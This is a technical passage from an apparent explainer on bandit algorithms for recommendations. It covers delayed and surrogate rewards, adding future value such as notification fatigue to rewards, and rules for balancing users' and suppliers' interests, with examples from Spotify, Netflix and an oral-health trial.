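new mean = μ + Σ_·E (Σ_EE + V_EE/n)⁻¹ (ȳ_E − μ_E)

new covariance = Σ − Σ_·E (Σ_EE + V_EE/n)⁻¹ Σ_E·

Σ_EE is the part of the matrix that covers only the early days, while Σ_·E and Σ_E· relate the early days to all 60. If more people than expected listen in the first week, the first formula raises the forecast for the eighth week by an amount that depends on how closely listening in those two weeks was related for past shows. The second formula reduces the forecast's uncertainty. When users are at different points in their 60 days, the system processes one trace at a time.

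The algorithm chooses a show by Thompson sampling. It draws a mean trace at random for each show and recommends the show whose trace has the highest 60-day total. This randomness helps when feedback is slow because it spreads recommendations over all the shows that could plausibly be best. An algorithm that always picks the show with the highest optimistic estimate repeats the same choice until new data changes the ranking. The estimates for each show also improve without further recommendations, because the traces of earlier listeners grow longer.

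### What early data can't settle

An invented example with only two outcomes per user, one early and one late, shows how much the early data can contribute. The reward is the late outcome. Each arm's early and late means have a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and individual users vary around each mean with a variance of 100. After the early outcomes of n users, the update rule gives

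variance of the late mean = 1 − 0.8² / (1 + 100/n) = 1 − 0.64n/(n + 100).

The last column of the table gives the variance, 100/(n + 100), if the team instead had the late outcomes of the same number of users.

| Users (invented example) | Variance of late mean, from early outcomes | Variance of late mean, from late outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
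| No limit | 0.36 | 0.00 |

Early outcomes reduce the variance a good deal at first, but never below 0.36, because 36 percent of the variation in late means is unrelated to the early means. Late outcomes from about 178 users would reduce the variance as much as early outcomes from an unlimited number of users.

This limit matters most when arms are similar. Even with unlimited early data, the team could be 95 percent sure which of two randomly drawn arms had the higher late mean for only about 22 percent of pairs. Early data can therefore help the team drop the worst arms quickly, but choosing between good ones usually requires late outcomes.

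The calculation also assumes that the correlation is 0.8, which the team can estimate only from arms whose late outcomes it has already seen. Suppose the app introduces a new format for which the correlation is 0.3. With unlimited early data, the model's estimated variance would still be 0.36, but the average squared error of its predictions would be 1.16, which is higher than the error of 1 the team would get by ignoring the early data.

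Early data therefore can't replace late outcomes. A team that stopped collecting late outcomes couldn't tell the better arms apart or notice that its model had gone out of date.

### The value of progressive feedback

Zhang's regret bound includes a measure of how much early data helps, called the value of progressive feedback (VoPF). This is the information that partial traces provide about an arm's mean reward, beyond what complete traces already provide. In the normal model,

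VoPF = ½ log(variance given complete traces only / variance given partial traces as well).

The expected regret per user on any day is then at most

exp(−VoPF) × σ_R √(2K log K / (σ_R²/σ_0² + n_c)),

plus a small error from dividing each day's users between arms in whole numbers. Here K is the number of arms and n_c the number of users with complete traces. The variance in reward between users of the same arm is σ_R², and the prior variance of the arms' mean rewards is σ_0².

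The second factor is the bound for a bandit that ignores partial traces, and using them multiplies that bound by exp(−VoPF). If early outcomes contain no information about the reward, exp(−VoPF) is 1 and the bound doesn't change. If they predict it perfectly, the bandit learns as fast as if there were no delay. In the two-outcome example, before any late outcomes arrive, exp(−VoPF) is the square root of the variance in the table's middle column. It is 0.70 with 400 users and at least 0.6 with any number. VoPF is calculated as if every user had tried every arm, and the factor of K in the bound accounts for each user trying only one.

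The bound is more useful for judging how much partial traces help than for predicting regret. With four arms and no late outcomes, it is 3.3 without early data and 2.0 with unlimited early data. Both values are well above the expected regret of choosing arms at random, which is about 1.03.

### Podcasts in simulation and on Spotify

Zhang tested the method on 8.77 million traces from podcasts released between September 2021 and March 2022. After training on 200 shows, the model predicted 60-day listening for 200 later shows fairly accurately from the first ten days.

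In simulations with 200 shows, a bandit that waited for the full reward learned nothing for 60 days. A bandit rewarded when the user came back on the second day did about as well until day 60, but its regret kept growing afterwards because it never learned which shows were best over two months. The bandit that used partial traces did only slightly worse than an idealised one that received all 60 days of data immediately.

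In another simulation, 60 shows were available at any time, and each day a new one replaced the oldest, so a show left at about the time its first complete traces arrived. Waiting for complete traces was no better than using the second-day proxy, and using partial traces more than halved the regret compared with either.

The method needs a good prior. When Zhang replaced the prior learned from past shows with an uninformative one, the algorithm did only about as well as the bandit that waited 60 days. It still received the same early data, but the new prior had no information about how that data related to later listening.

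Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users, on a home-page shelf of podcasts that the user had not heard before. Both versions ranked shows by

P(user tries the show, if shown it) × E(active days with the show over 60 days, if they try it).

The control version estimated the second factor only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a default value. The treatment version also used partial traces.

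The two versions showed recent releases about equally often, but each showing in the treatment led to nearly 30 percent more discoveries and over 50 percent more listening in the following 60 days. Each discovery therefore led to at least 15 percent more listening. Much of the improvement seems to have come from showing the less durable half of the new releases less often.

Across the whole shelf, including older shows, active days per showing rose by 7 percent and minutes by more than 10 percent, but discoveries fell slightly. A team judging the test by discoveries alone might have rejected the treatment.

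This is strong evidence for the predictions, and Spotify later used the method more widely for podcast recommendations. It doesn't test the full bandit algorithm, because both versions always ranked shows by estimated score and never explored on purpose. The results include only listening to shows that people discovered through the shelf, so we can't tell whether people used Spotify more overall or listened to these podcasts instead of something else.

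### Buying some of the true outcomes

True outcomes can also be scarce because they are expensive to measure. A health app can record physical activity automatically, but broader health outcomes are harder to assess. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) proposes an algorithm for this situation, the Audited Surrogate Bandit. In each of T rounds, it chooses an arm, observes a free surrogate, and then decides whether to measure the true outcome, Y, which it can do at most B times in total.

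The algorithm has to learn from a few bought outcomes and many predictions without letting errors in the predictions distort the result. It does this by computing a corrected reward for each round:

Φ = h + (Q/ρ)(Y − h).

Here h is a prediction of Y from the context, the arm and the surrogate. The algorithm buys the outcome with probability ρ, and Q is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose h is 0.6, ρ is 0.25, and the true outcome would be 0.4. If the algorithm buys the true outcome, Φ is 0.6 + 4 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.2. Otherwise, Φ is 0.6. The average is 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.4, which is the true outcome. The same holds for any prediction, because the algorithm applies the correction with probability ρ and divides it by ρ, so on average it adds Y − h. A bad prediction only adds noise. If h were 0.9, Φ would still average 0.4, but its standard deviation would rise from 0.35 to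 0.87. The doubly robust estimator in the previous section works the same way.

Φ is unbiased only if the algorithm knows ρ, keeps it above zero wherever the outcome could affect the choice of policy, and decides at random whether to obtain the outcome, based only on what it has already seen. A survey can easily violate the last condition. If satisfied users are more likely to answer, the real probability of getting an answer depends on the answer itself, and the correction no longer works.

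Lee and Kosorok's algorithm is more likely to obtain a user's long-term outcome when it is relevant to choosing between policies and when it is still uncertain once the surrogate is known. If all the policies under consideration would choose the same arm for a user, that user's outcome can't help to choose between them. If the surrogate shows that a listener skipped a podcast after two seconds, there is probably little left to learn, but the long-term outcome is harder to guess if they stopped halfway through.

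They also show that seeing the surrogate before deciding can greatly reduce regret. In one constructed problem with two arms, the surrogate reveals whether the outcome will be informative but not which arm is better. An algorithm that sees the surrogate first can wait for an informative round, and its expected regret is at most 0.5. Any algorithm that must decide beforehand can have expected regret of at least T/(8B), where T is the number of rounds and B the number of purchases. With 100,000 rounds and 1,000 purchases, that is 12.5.

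With K arms and N candidate policies, the algorithm's regret compared with the best of those policies is at most about

√(KT log N) × (1 + √(T/B)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. If it buys every outcome, the second factor is 2. If it buys 4 percent of them, the factor is 6, so the bound is three times as high. This holds even if the predictions are poor. Lee and Kosorok also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on √(T/B) in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a surrogate that is always the same and therefore contains no information, so a good surrogate may still allow much faster learning.

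The algorithm was tested on KuaiRec, a public dataset that records how users responded to nearly all the short videos in a collection. In each of 22,417 rounds, the bandit chose one of five videos. It could see for free whether the user played the video for more than seven seconds, which was the surrogate, and could pay to see the outcome, which was the share of the video the user watched. The algorithm was compared with a version that decided which outcomes to buy by relevance alone.

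Adding the surrogate helped most when the algorithm could buy between 4 and 8 percent of outcomes. With a budget of 2 percent, the initial phase, in which the algorithm buys every outcome, used 77 percent of the purchases and left few to allocate. With much larger budgets, both versions had plenty of true outcomes. The experiment didn't include a bandit trained on the seven-second signal alone, so it doesn't show how much a team would gain by buying outcomes.

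In Lee and Kosorok's setting, a bought outcome also arrives immediately. Their method makes good use of a limited number of true outcomes but doesn't shorten the wait for them. If the audio app paid for a survey two months after a recommendation, it would still have to wait those two months for the answer.

### Falling back on true feedback

A bandit can also learn how much to rely on its surrogate by comparing it with true rewards. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a bandit that chooses which large language model answers each query. The reward is the answer's accuracy minus a penalty for its cost. A predictor trained on past performance data estimates how some of the other models would have done.

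The simpler version of the algorithm corrects each model's predicted rewards for their average error, then learns from true and predicted rewards together. If the predictions are good, m extra predicted rewards per round make a problem with K arms about as hard as one with K/(m + 1) arms. With 12 models and three predictions per query, the problem is about as hard as choosing among three models. But the regret bound also has a term that grows with the noise in the predictions, and this term can outweigh the gain.

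The second version runs two learners, one that uses only true rewards and one that also uses predictions. It mixes their choices and gradually gives more weight to the one that appears to be doing better. Its regret bound is the smaller of the two learners' bounds, plus some overhead, so with poor predictions it should perform only slightly worse than a bandit that never used them.

The experiments support keeping the learners separate. On two benchmarks with three levels of cost sensitivity each, the version with two learners did better in all six cases than LinUCB, a standard bandit that uses no predictions. The simpler version with linear models did worse than LinUCB in five of the six. Across three benchmarks, the two-learner version's average improvement over the strongest competing online method ranged from 0.8 to 7 percent.

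The guarantee is limited because it assumes that the predictor's average error for each model is constant, while Sridhar and colleagues found that errors also varied with the query. The algorithm also uses predicted rewards to estimate the second learner's performance, so some biases in the predictor could make that learner look better than it is.

The method also assumes that a true reward arrives in every round, which makes it hard to apply to the audio app. For the first 60 days the app would have no true rewards and would have to rely on early signals and what it had learned from older arms.

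## Putting fatigue, habit and other future effects into the reward

Suppose the team behind the invented audio app also trains a bandit to decide each day whether to send a user a push notification. The reward is 1 if the user visits that day and 0 otherwise. A notification brings in some people who would have stayed away and puts off hardly anyone on the same day, so the bandit learns to send one almost every day. Later, users get tired of the messages and turn them off. O’Brien, Wu and colleagues, in *Is now a good time?*, warn of this problem at Twitter. Their use of reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications improved retention in a live test.

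The bandit can't learn about this harm from its own data. Once a user opts out, the bandit makes no more choices for them, so their lost visits never show up as low rewards. Immediate rewards also undervalue anything that builds a habit. A podcast that someone will follow for months earns no more reward on the first day than a clip they forget by evening.

### Adding the value of the user's future

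The solution is to add an estimate of future value to the immediate reward. Let s be the user's state, meaning everything the system knows that could affect their later behaviour, such as how many notifications they got last week and whether they still accept them. Let V_old(s) be the total future reward, discounted by a daily factor γ slightly below 1, that the team can expect from a user in state s if the current policy keeps making the choices. If an arm earns r now and leaves the user in state s′, the new reward is

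r + γ V_old(s′).

The average of this reward for a given state and arm is called the Q-function:

Q_old(s, a) = E[r + γ V_old(s′) | s, a].

Now suppose a new policy always picks the arm with the highest Q_old. According to the policy improvement theorem, it can't do worse than the old one. To see why, imagine using the new policy for one day and then going back to the old one. The new policy could have made the same choice as the old one, and departs from it only for an arm with a higher Q_old, so this plan is worth at least V_old(s). Using the new policy on the second day as well is at least as good again, because the same argument applies in whatever state the user has reached. Extending this to every later day gives

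V_old(s) ≤ E[r₁ + γ V_old(s₂)] ≤ E[r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² V_old(s₃)] ≤ … ≤ V_new(s),

where the new policy makes every choice before the last state in each expression. A bandit trained on the new reward still makes one choice at a time, but it now takes the user's future into account.

In the invented app, suppose a notification adds 0.10 visits today, and a user who still accepts notifications will make 30 more future visits than if they had opted out. If the notification raises the risk of opting out by 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.002 × 30 = 0.06 visits, for a net gain of 0.04. If it raises the risk by 0.4 points, the expected loss is 0.12 visits, for a net loss of 0.02. The notification breaks even when it raises the risk by about 0.33 points.

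A bandit rewarded for same-day visits would send the notification in both cases. With a million users at the higher opt-out risk, the app would gain 100,000 visits today but lose 120,000 later visits because 4,000 people would opt out.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem guarantees only one step of improvement, because V_old is calculated as if the old policy stays in place. If that policy sends too many notifications, users who are still reachable today will probably opt out soon anyway, so keeping them reachable is worth less than it would be under a better policy. Suppose the app stops sending its riskiest notifications, and the value of a reachable user rises from 30 visits to 40. A notification with an opt-out risk of 0.3 percentage points then goes from a net gain of 0.01 visits to a net loss of 0.02. To catch this, the team has to estimate future value again under the new policy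 and then update the policy a second time.

The theorem also assumes that the team knows Q_old exactly. If its estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the new policy may be worse than the old one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With a daily discount factor of 59/60, an error of 0.02 visits per choice could lose up to 2.4 visits per user. This is a worst case, but errors of that size are easy to make. Even if nobody opted out without a notification, the team would need to send about 36,000 notifications to distinguish a risk of 0.4 points from the break-even risk by two standard errors. It would need about that many for each group of users it wanted to treat separately.

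The value of a reachable user is harder to estimate than the opt-out risk. People who turn off notifications are probably less interested in the app to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else exaggerates how many visits are lost when someone opts out. If this comparison gave a value of 60 visits instead of 30, the bandit would stop sending even the notifications with a risk of 0.2 points, which are worth sending.

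Finally, the calculation assumes the rest of the product stays the same. Suppose two teams each plan to send one extra notification a day, and each correctly estimates that its own would add a net 0.04 visits. If getting both on the same day annoys people enough to raise the opt-out risk by 0.8 points in total, the pair adds 0.20 visits but loses 0.24, a net loss of 0.04. Maystre and colleagues describe a similar coordination problem at Spotify, where separate teams optimise the home page, search results and playlists for immediate outcomes.

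### Listening habits at Spotify

Maystre and colleagues applied the policy improvement idea to one component of Spotify's recommender at a time. They assumed that recommendations have long-term effects mainly by starting habits with particular shows, so they predicted only future listening to the recommended show.

For a given user and show, their formula is

value = [P(listen today if shown) − P(listen today if not shown)] × [1 + γ V(listened) − γ V(did not listen)].

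Here V, which Maystre and colleagues call stickiness, is the expected number of future days on which the user will listen to the show, given their tastes and their history with it. The first bracket measures how much the recommendation changes today's behaviour, and the second measures how much a listen today is worth, counting today as one day.

The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The current system chooses recommendations with some randomness, so that the logs support causal comparisons.
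- Recommending one show doesn't affect how much the user listens to others.
- A recommendation affects future listening only through the user's updated history with the show, so it makes no difference whether they found it on the home page or through a search.
- A few summaries of the user's tastes, context and listening history contain all the information needed for the predictions.
- Each user leaves Spotify with the same fixed probability each day, whatever it recommends.

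Because of the last assumption, the formula measures future listening but not any effect on whether people stay with the service. Maystre and colleagues also acknowledge that the second assumption is probably false, since a successful recommendation may replace other listening and a poor one may annoy the user.

For shows that a user has never tried, the formula becomes much simpler. When Spotify selected new shows for a randomly chosen group but didn't display them, these users were about a tenth as likely to discover the shows on their own. The terms for what happens without a recommendation are therefore close to zero, which leaves

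value ≈ P(user tries the show) × (1 + expected later days with it).

Spotify later used the same kind of score to test predictions from partial listening traces. In the invented app, suppose 18 percent of users try the podcast when they see it and then return to it on four more days, while 30 percent try the viral clip and never return to it. The podcast scores 0.18 × 5 = 0.90 and the clip 0.30. The podcast's score is much higher than the 0.10 extra active days in the earlier table because people would have opened the app on most of those days anyway.

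Maystre and colleagues first tested the formula on a banner at the top of the home screen. Editors in 12 markets each chose 3 to 74 shows, and each user received one recommendation. The control policy picked the show the user was most likely to try. For 37 percent of users, all the policies in the test picked the same show. Among the rest, the long-term policy led to 81 percent more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days and 32 percent more days of listening to it, even though fewer people tried it. The predictions of later listening were almost perfectly calibrated. Because the training data came from discoveries all over the app, this calibration supports the assumption that people who find a show through the banner behave like those who find it elsewhere.

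The 81 percent figure covers only listening to the recommended show, not total podcast listening. Spotify measured the total in a larger test, which for nine weeks displayed a shelf of podcast recommendations near the top of the home screen, chosen from tens of thousands of shows. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7 percent higher with the long-term policy than with the control policy. Over the first six weeks, listening to newly discovered podcasts rose by 6.2 percent. The number of users who found a show they listened to on at least three days and for at least two hours rose by 5.4 percent.

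The gain in total podcast listening shows that the new shows didn't simply replace other podcasts, though they may have replaced music. The effect took many weeks to build up.

What users would do without a recommendation matters much more for shows they already know. A user who listened to a daily news podcast every morning last week will probably listen today whatever the home page displays. Spotify's data on three podcasts suggested that recommendations often make the biggest difference to people who listen less regularly, though Maystre and colleagues had not yet confirmed this in a live test. Instagram uses similar reasoning for notifications. It used causal inference to identify very active users who were likely to see the content anyway, and then sent them fewer notifications (Meta, 2022).

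### A cost for burden in a tooth-brushing trial

Spotify had listening data from hundreds of millions of people, but a health trial may have fewer than a hundred participants. Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. Its algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a prompt, making 140 decisions per person over 70 days. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judged that this was too little data to learn how each prompt affects a participant's future, so they used a contextual bandit and added a fixed penalty to its reward.

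The outcome they wanted to improve was brushing quality, Q, which is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. They believed that a prompt could only help or do nothing for the next brushing session, so a bandit rewarded with Q alone would have little reason to hold back. Too many prompts might still annoy people or teach them to ignore the app. The bandit's reward was therefore

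R = Q − C,

where C is zero if the app sends no prompt. If it does send one,

C = ξ₁ × 1{B̄ > b and Ā > a₁} + ξ₂ × 1{Ā > a₂}.

B̄ is the participant's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of recent decisions that led to a prompt. Both give more weight to recent days. Dental and behavioural experts helped set the thresholds at b = 111 seconds, a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.8. The planned penalties, ξ₁ and ξ₂, were both 100.

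With these values, the penalty for a prompt is 0 if the participant has brushed for 60 seconds on average and received prompts 60 percent of the time. If they have averaged 120 seconds with the same share of prompts, the penalty is 100, because the team expected good brushers to lose patience sooner. If the share of prompts rises to 90 percent, the penalty is 100 for the poor brusher and 200 for the good one.

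Trella and colleagues describe C as a crude proxy for a term in the exact calculation. Sending a prompt is the better choice if its immediate benefit exceeds

γ × (future value after no prompt − future value after a prompt).

An ordinary bandit treats this difference as zero. The penalty makes it positive when fatigue seems likely, without adding anything for the algorithm to learn during the trial.

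Trella and colleagues chose the penalties by simulation, using brushing data from 13 people in an earlier study. That study had sent no messages, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond to prompts and how quickly they would tire of them. They tried three levels of fatigue and measured brushing quality both on average and among people in the bottom quarter. A reward with no penalty did worst in all six comparisons.

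In the simulation, people became less responsive when they crossed the same thresholds that triggered the penalty. The result therefore shows that a penalty helps if the team's theory of fatigue is right, but it is not evidence for the theory.

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants. It used a reward of this form, but the team planned to judge the results by brushing quality, not the reward, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). The penalty could make prompts less likely but never rule them out, because the algorithm kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1 so that researchers could estimate the effects of prompts afterwards.

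Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, examined what the algorithm had learned about 16 combinations of circumstances by comparing the real trial with 500 simulated reruns for each, in which prompts made no difference in those circumstances. Prompts appeared to work in the evening for people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They appeared not to work in the morning for people who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. The apparent benefit of morning prompts for poor brushers may have been due to chance, because the simulations produced much the same pattern.

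These findings are plausible, but they don't show that the burden term worked. The algorithm learned from the reward after the penalty had been subtracted, so it may have rated prompts as ineffective partly because of the penalty. The study also had no comparison group, because every participant received the intervention (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, 2024). Trella and colleagues left the main health analysis to a later paper.

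Many prompts also came too late. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found that participants had brushed before the prompt arrived in 47.6 percent of the 1,808 half-day periods that included both a prompt and brushing. The app scheduled prompts using the brushing times that participants reported at the start, and never updated those times. A late prompt can't improve a session that is already over, so the delays would have made any real benefit of prompting harder for the algorithm to detect.

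Gullapalli and colleagues developed a method that predicts each person's brushing time from their recent behaviour. On the trial's data, it raised the share of brushing sessions that began within three hours after a scheduled prompt time from about 43 to 54 percent. A new randomised trial uses the method. According to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the planned enrolment is 230 people and the trial should finish in September 2027. The control group uses the toothbrush and the app without coaching, so the trial can test whether the coaching works, but to test the burden term, researchers would have to randomise people between rewards with and without it.

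### Choosing the objective on a slower timescale

A team can also use two policies instead of putting a value on each choice's future effects. A fast policy picks individual messages or recommendations, while a slow policy sets how the fast one should behave over the next week or month and learns from longer-term outcomes.

Twitter used a simple version of this idea for notifications. The company grouped users by how often they logged in and opened notifications, then live-tested different notification limits for each group. Twitter's *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume* explains that the company chose limits that did well on both logins and reachability, meaning whether it could still send the user notifications.

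*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) turns the idea into a general method. The method first uses plentiful short-term data to build a set of fast policies. One way is to train a single policy and adjust it, for example with a stricter clickbait filter or a boost for more varied content. Another is to train several policies on different combinations of clicks, likes and purchases. The slow policy then chooses among the fast policies for each user, treating each one as an arm. Its reward is a later outcome, such as a return visit the following week or a renewed subscription. When the fast policies were trained on different rewards, the slow policy in effect learns how to weight clicks, likes and purchases.

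For example, the invented app could have one fast policy that maximises clicks and another that maximises finished items. At the start of each week, the slow policy would pick one of them for each user, and at the end of its measurement period it would receive the number of days the user had been active. The team would log the probability of each weekly choice so that it could evaluate other slow policies with the off-policy correction from the first section.

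One advantage is that a week of choices has a larger effect than a single choice. In the earlier table, showing the podcast instead of the viral clip adds 0.08 active days. If the standard deviation between users is 15 days, the team needs about 280,000 users per group for that difference to be two standard errors. If the slow policy determines seven showings and their effects add up, the difference is 0.56 days, and the team needs only about 5,700 users per group. The effects may not add up exactly, but even with a smaller total, the team would need far fewer users than for a single choice.

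Rastogi and colleagues give another reason to expect faster learning. Suppose the team starts with a probability distribution P over possible policies and, after seeing n long-term outcomes, settles on a distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the estimated and true long-term value of Q is at most on the order of

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. If short-term training has already produced a policy close to the best long-term one, the team can centre P on it, and needs fewer long-term outcomes to reach a given accuracy. In an example with 50 parameters, short-term data is enough to learn 49 of them well, and only one needs long-term data. This reduces the number of long-term outcomes required by about 98 percent.

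The size of the saving depends on the assumption that the short-term policy is nearly right. If rewarding clicks has taught a recommender to show the wrong content in most situations, the short-term policy is a poor starting point. Rastogi and colleagues report that their method worked in three experiments on recommender and conversational systems, some with two levels of policy and some with three.

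A slow policy can still miss some future effects because it is itself a bandit. If it chooses a plan each week and its reward covers only that week, the reward leaves out fatigue that carries over into the next week. The team can measure the slow reward over a longer period or add an estimate of future value to it, but then the team faces the same delays and estimation errors as before, with fewer and larger decisions.

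### Netflix's weekly message plans

Netflix sends hundreds of millions of personalised push notifications, emails and in-app alerts, and now uses two policies to manage them. Its previous system predicted the short-term effect of each message and sent those that scored above a threshold. According to *Thinking Fast & Slow for a Personalized Notification System* (Wood, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), this approach missed the cumulative effects of many messages. It also tied the number of messages to their content, so lowering the threshold to send more messages changed which kinds people received.

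In the new system, the slow policy picks a plan for each member, for instance once a week, from roughly 100 combinations of push and email frequencies. It chooses the plan with the highest utility:

U(member, plan) = Σ_k w_k × Reward_k(member, plan) − Cost(plan).

The rewards include predictions of whether the member will engage with Netflix and whether they will tire of the messages or opt out. The fast policy then chooses the best message whenever there is an opportunity to send one. In the simplest version, the system converts the plan into a probability of sending at each opportunity. If a member's plan allows three push notifications a week and there is one opportunity a day, the system would send one with probability 3/7 each day.

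Wood and colleagues found that predicting fatigue was not enough to limit the number of messages. Members rarely give explicit negative feedback, so the predicted harm of one more message was close to zero, and the slow policy tended to choose the highest frequency. They therefore added the same per-message penalty for every member and tuned it with live experiments and offline measurements.

The penalty per message largely determines how many messages the system sends. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first message in a week adds 0.30 visits, and the next six add 0.20, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. With no penalty, it is best to send all seven. With a penalty of 0.05 visits per message, it is best to send four, and with a penalty of 0.10, three. The team therefore has to justify the penalty with evidence about long-term harm, which can take a long time to collect, as in Facebook's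 year-long notification experiment.

Wood and colleagues report that the change produced one of their largest improvements in a production metric, with the biggest gains among members who watch less often. They don't name the metric or give figures. The new system also extended the time horizon, added the message cost and separated frequency from content, so we can't tell from the overall result how much each change contributed.

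## Combining the objectives of users, suppliers and the platform

Adding future effects to the reward makes it a better measure of one party's interests, but other parties have interests too. In the invented audio app, the podcast series adds the most active days, while the local album brings the most income to small suppliers. The team can't maximise both, so it needs a rule for combining them.

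### Who gains and who loses

*Incorporating System-Level Objectives into Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, 2019) names three main stakeholders: the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers of the recommended items, and the platform. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) adds that society is sometimes a fourth, and uses a hotel booking site to illustrate competing interests. A guest may want a cheap room near the city centre. Owners pay a commission on each booking and want as many suitable guests as possible to see their hotels. The site earns more if it recommends slightly more expensive hotels, at the guest's expense. But it also has to give every hotel a reasonable chance of being booked, or owners may stop listing with it.

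In the audio app, listeners want something good to play and suppliers want an audience. Suppliers compete because each time the app shows one supplier's work, it passes over the others'. Advertisers pay to reach listeners and lose money if those listeners skip the ads. The company needs both listeners and suppliers to stay. The public may care whether local music finds an audience, although it has no part in the transaction.

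Interests also differ within each group. The app measures total supplier income, which might go to one musician or to a hundred. Abdollahpouri calls objectives such as fair exposure "global", because a team can judge them only from all users' recommendations together. For example, two systems might each recommend five items to each of two users, with the same total popularity, but one might cover ten different items and the other only five. A bandit can pursue a global objective over many rounds without balancing it in each one.

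How much these objectives conflict is an empirical question. *Mostra* (Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 million listening sessions at Spotify. Sessions with a larger share of tracks by emerging artists, or of tracks the company wanted to promote, had about the same completion rate as other sessions. Completion rates were lower in sessions with more tracks by artists new to the listener. Bugliarello and colleagues count such discovery as a platform objective, but also cite evidence that it is a main reason people keep their subscriptions. This conflict may therefore be partly between what listeners enjoy now and what they will value later. The correlations come from tracks Spotify was already playing, so they don't show what would happen if it promoted many more emerging artists.

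### One table, several answers

The podcast (B) dominates the viral clip (A) because it adds more active days (0.10 against 0.02) and brings more supplier income ($0.02 against nothing). The local album (C) and the new-artist playlist (D) also dominate A, so A can be ruled out. B, C and D are all Pareto-optimal, because none of them is at least as good as another on both objectives and better on one. But as Mehrotra and Carterette (2020) point out in *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 3*, Pareto optimality doesn't imply equality or fairness, since giving everything to one party can be Pareto-optimal.

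The team can also alternate between arms. If it shows B 43.75 percent of the time and C the rest, average supplier income is $0.065, the same as with D, but the average gain is 0.0775 active days instead of 0.075. So D is worse than this mixture, even though it is Pareto-optimal among single arms.

The table shows what each rule chooses. Maximin and the Gini index use each objective's value divided by its best value among the four arms, which is 0.10 for both objectives. The podcast then scores 1 for active days and 0.2 for supplier income, the album scores 0.6 and 1, and the playlist scores 0.75 and 0.65.

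| Rule (invented example) | Best single arm | Best choice with mixing | Active days | Supplier income (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w below 0.5 | B | B | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Weighted sum, w above 0.5 | C | C | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| Floor of $0.05 on supplier income | D | 62.5% B, 37.5% C | 0.085 | 0.050 |
| Maximin | D | 1/3 B, 2/3 C | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Nash product | C | C | 0.060 | 0.100 |
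| Generalised Gini index, weights 1 and 0.25 | C | 1/3 B, 2/3 C | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Strict priority, active days first | B | B | 0.100 | 0.020 |

The last two columns give averages per showing when the team allows mixing. All seven rows use the same four arms and measurements, so they differ only in the weight given to listeners relative to suppliers.

### Weighted sums

The usual method is scalarisation by a weighted sum, which *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* describes as common in recommender systems. For the app, the reward is

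R = active days + w × supplier income,

where w is the number of active days the team would give up for one dollar of supplier income. The podcast scores 0.10 + 0.02w and the album 0.06 + 0.10w, so they tie at w = 0.5 with a score of 0.11. The playlist then scores 0.1075. Below 0.5 the podcast wins and above 0.5 the album does, so no weight ever selects the playlist.

Zheng and Wang (2021) explain in *Multi-Objective Recommendations* that a weighted sum with positive weights always selects a Pareto-optimal option, but can't select one that lies in a dent in the Pareto front, the curve that the Pareto-optimal options form. The playlist is in such a dent, just below the line between the podcast and the album.

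Missing the playlist does little harm if the team can mix arms. The larger problem is the rule's sensitivity to w. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 increases supplier income from $0.02 to $0.10 per showing. When w is exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two arms has the same score, so the rule doesn't favor a moderate one.

Using context can make this jump more gradual. Suppose half the listeners like local music and lose only 0.01 active days if they see the album instead of the podcast, while the other half lose 0.07. The average loss is still 0.04. For any w between 0.125 and 0.875, a contextual bandit would show the album to the first group and the podcast to the second. This gives 0.095 active days and $0.06 per showing. Choosing between the two arms at random would give the same income but only 0.08 active days.

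A team that uses a weighted sum assumes that it can compare the size of one party's gain with another's. It also assumes a constant exchange rate between them, so an extra dollar for suppliers counts the same whether they are struggling or prosperous. These assumptions are reasonable when both objectives are sources of revenue for the same company, but harder to defend when the system reduces one person's income to increase another's enjoyment. The next section covers how teams choose the weights.

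### A floor on one objective

Instead of setting an exchange rate, the team can maximise one objective and require a minimum on the other:

maximise active days, subject to supplier income ≥ $0.05.

Zheng and Wang call this the ε-constraint method. Only the album and the playlist meet the floor on their own, and the playlist adds more active days. If the team mixes arms, it can show the podcast 62.5 percent of the time and the album 37.5 percent. Supplier income is then 0.625 × 0.02 + 0.375 × 0.10 = $0.05, and the gain is 0.085 active days.

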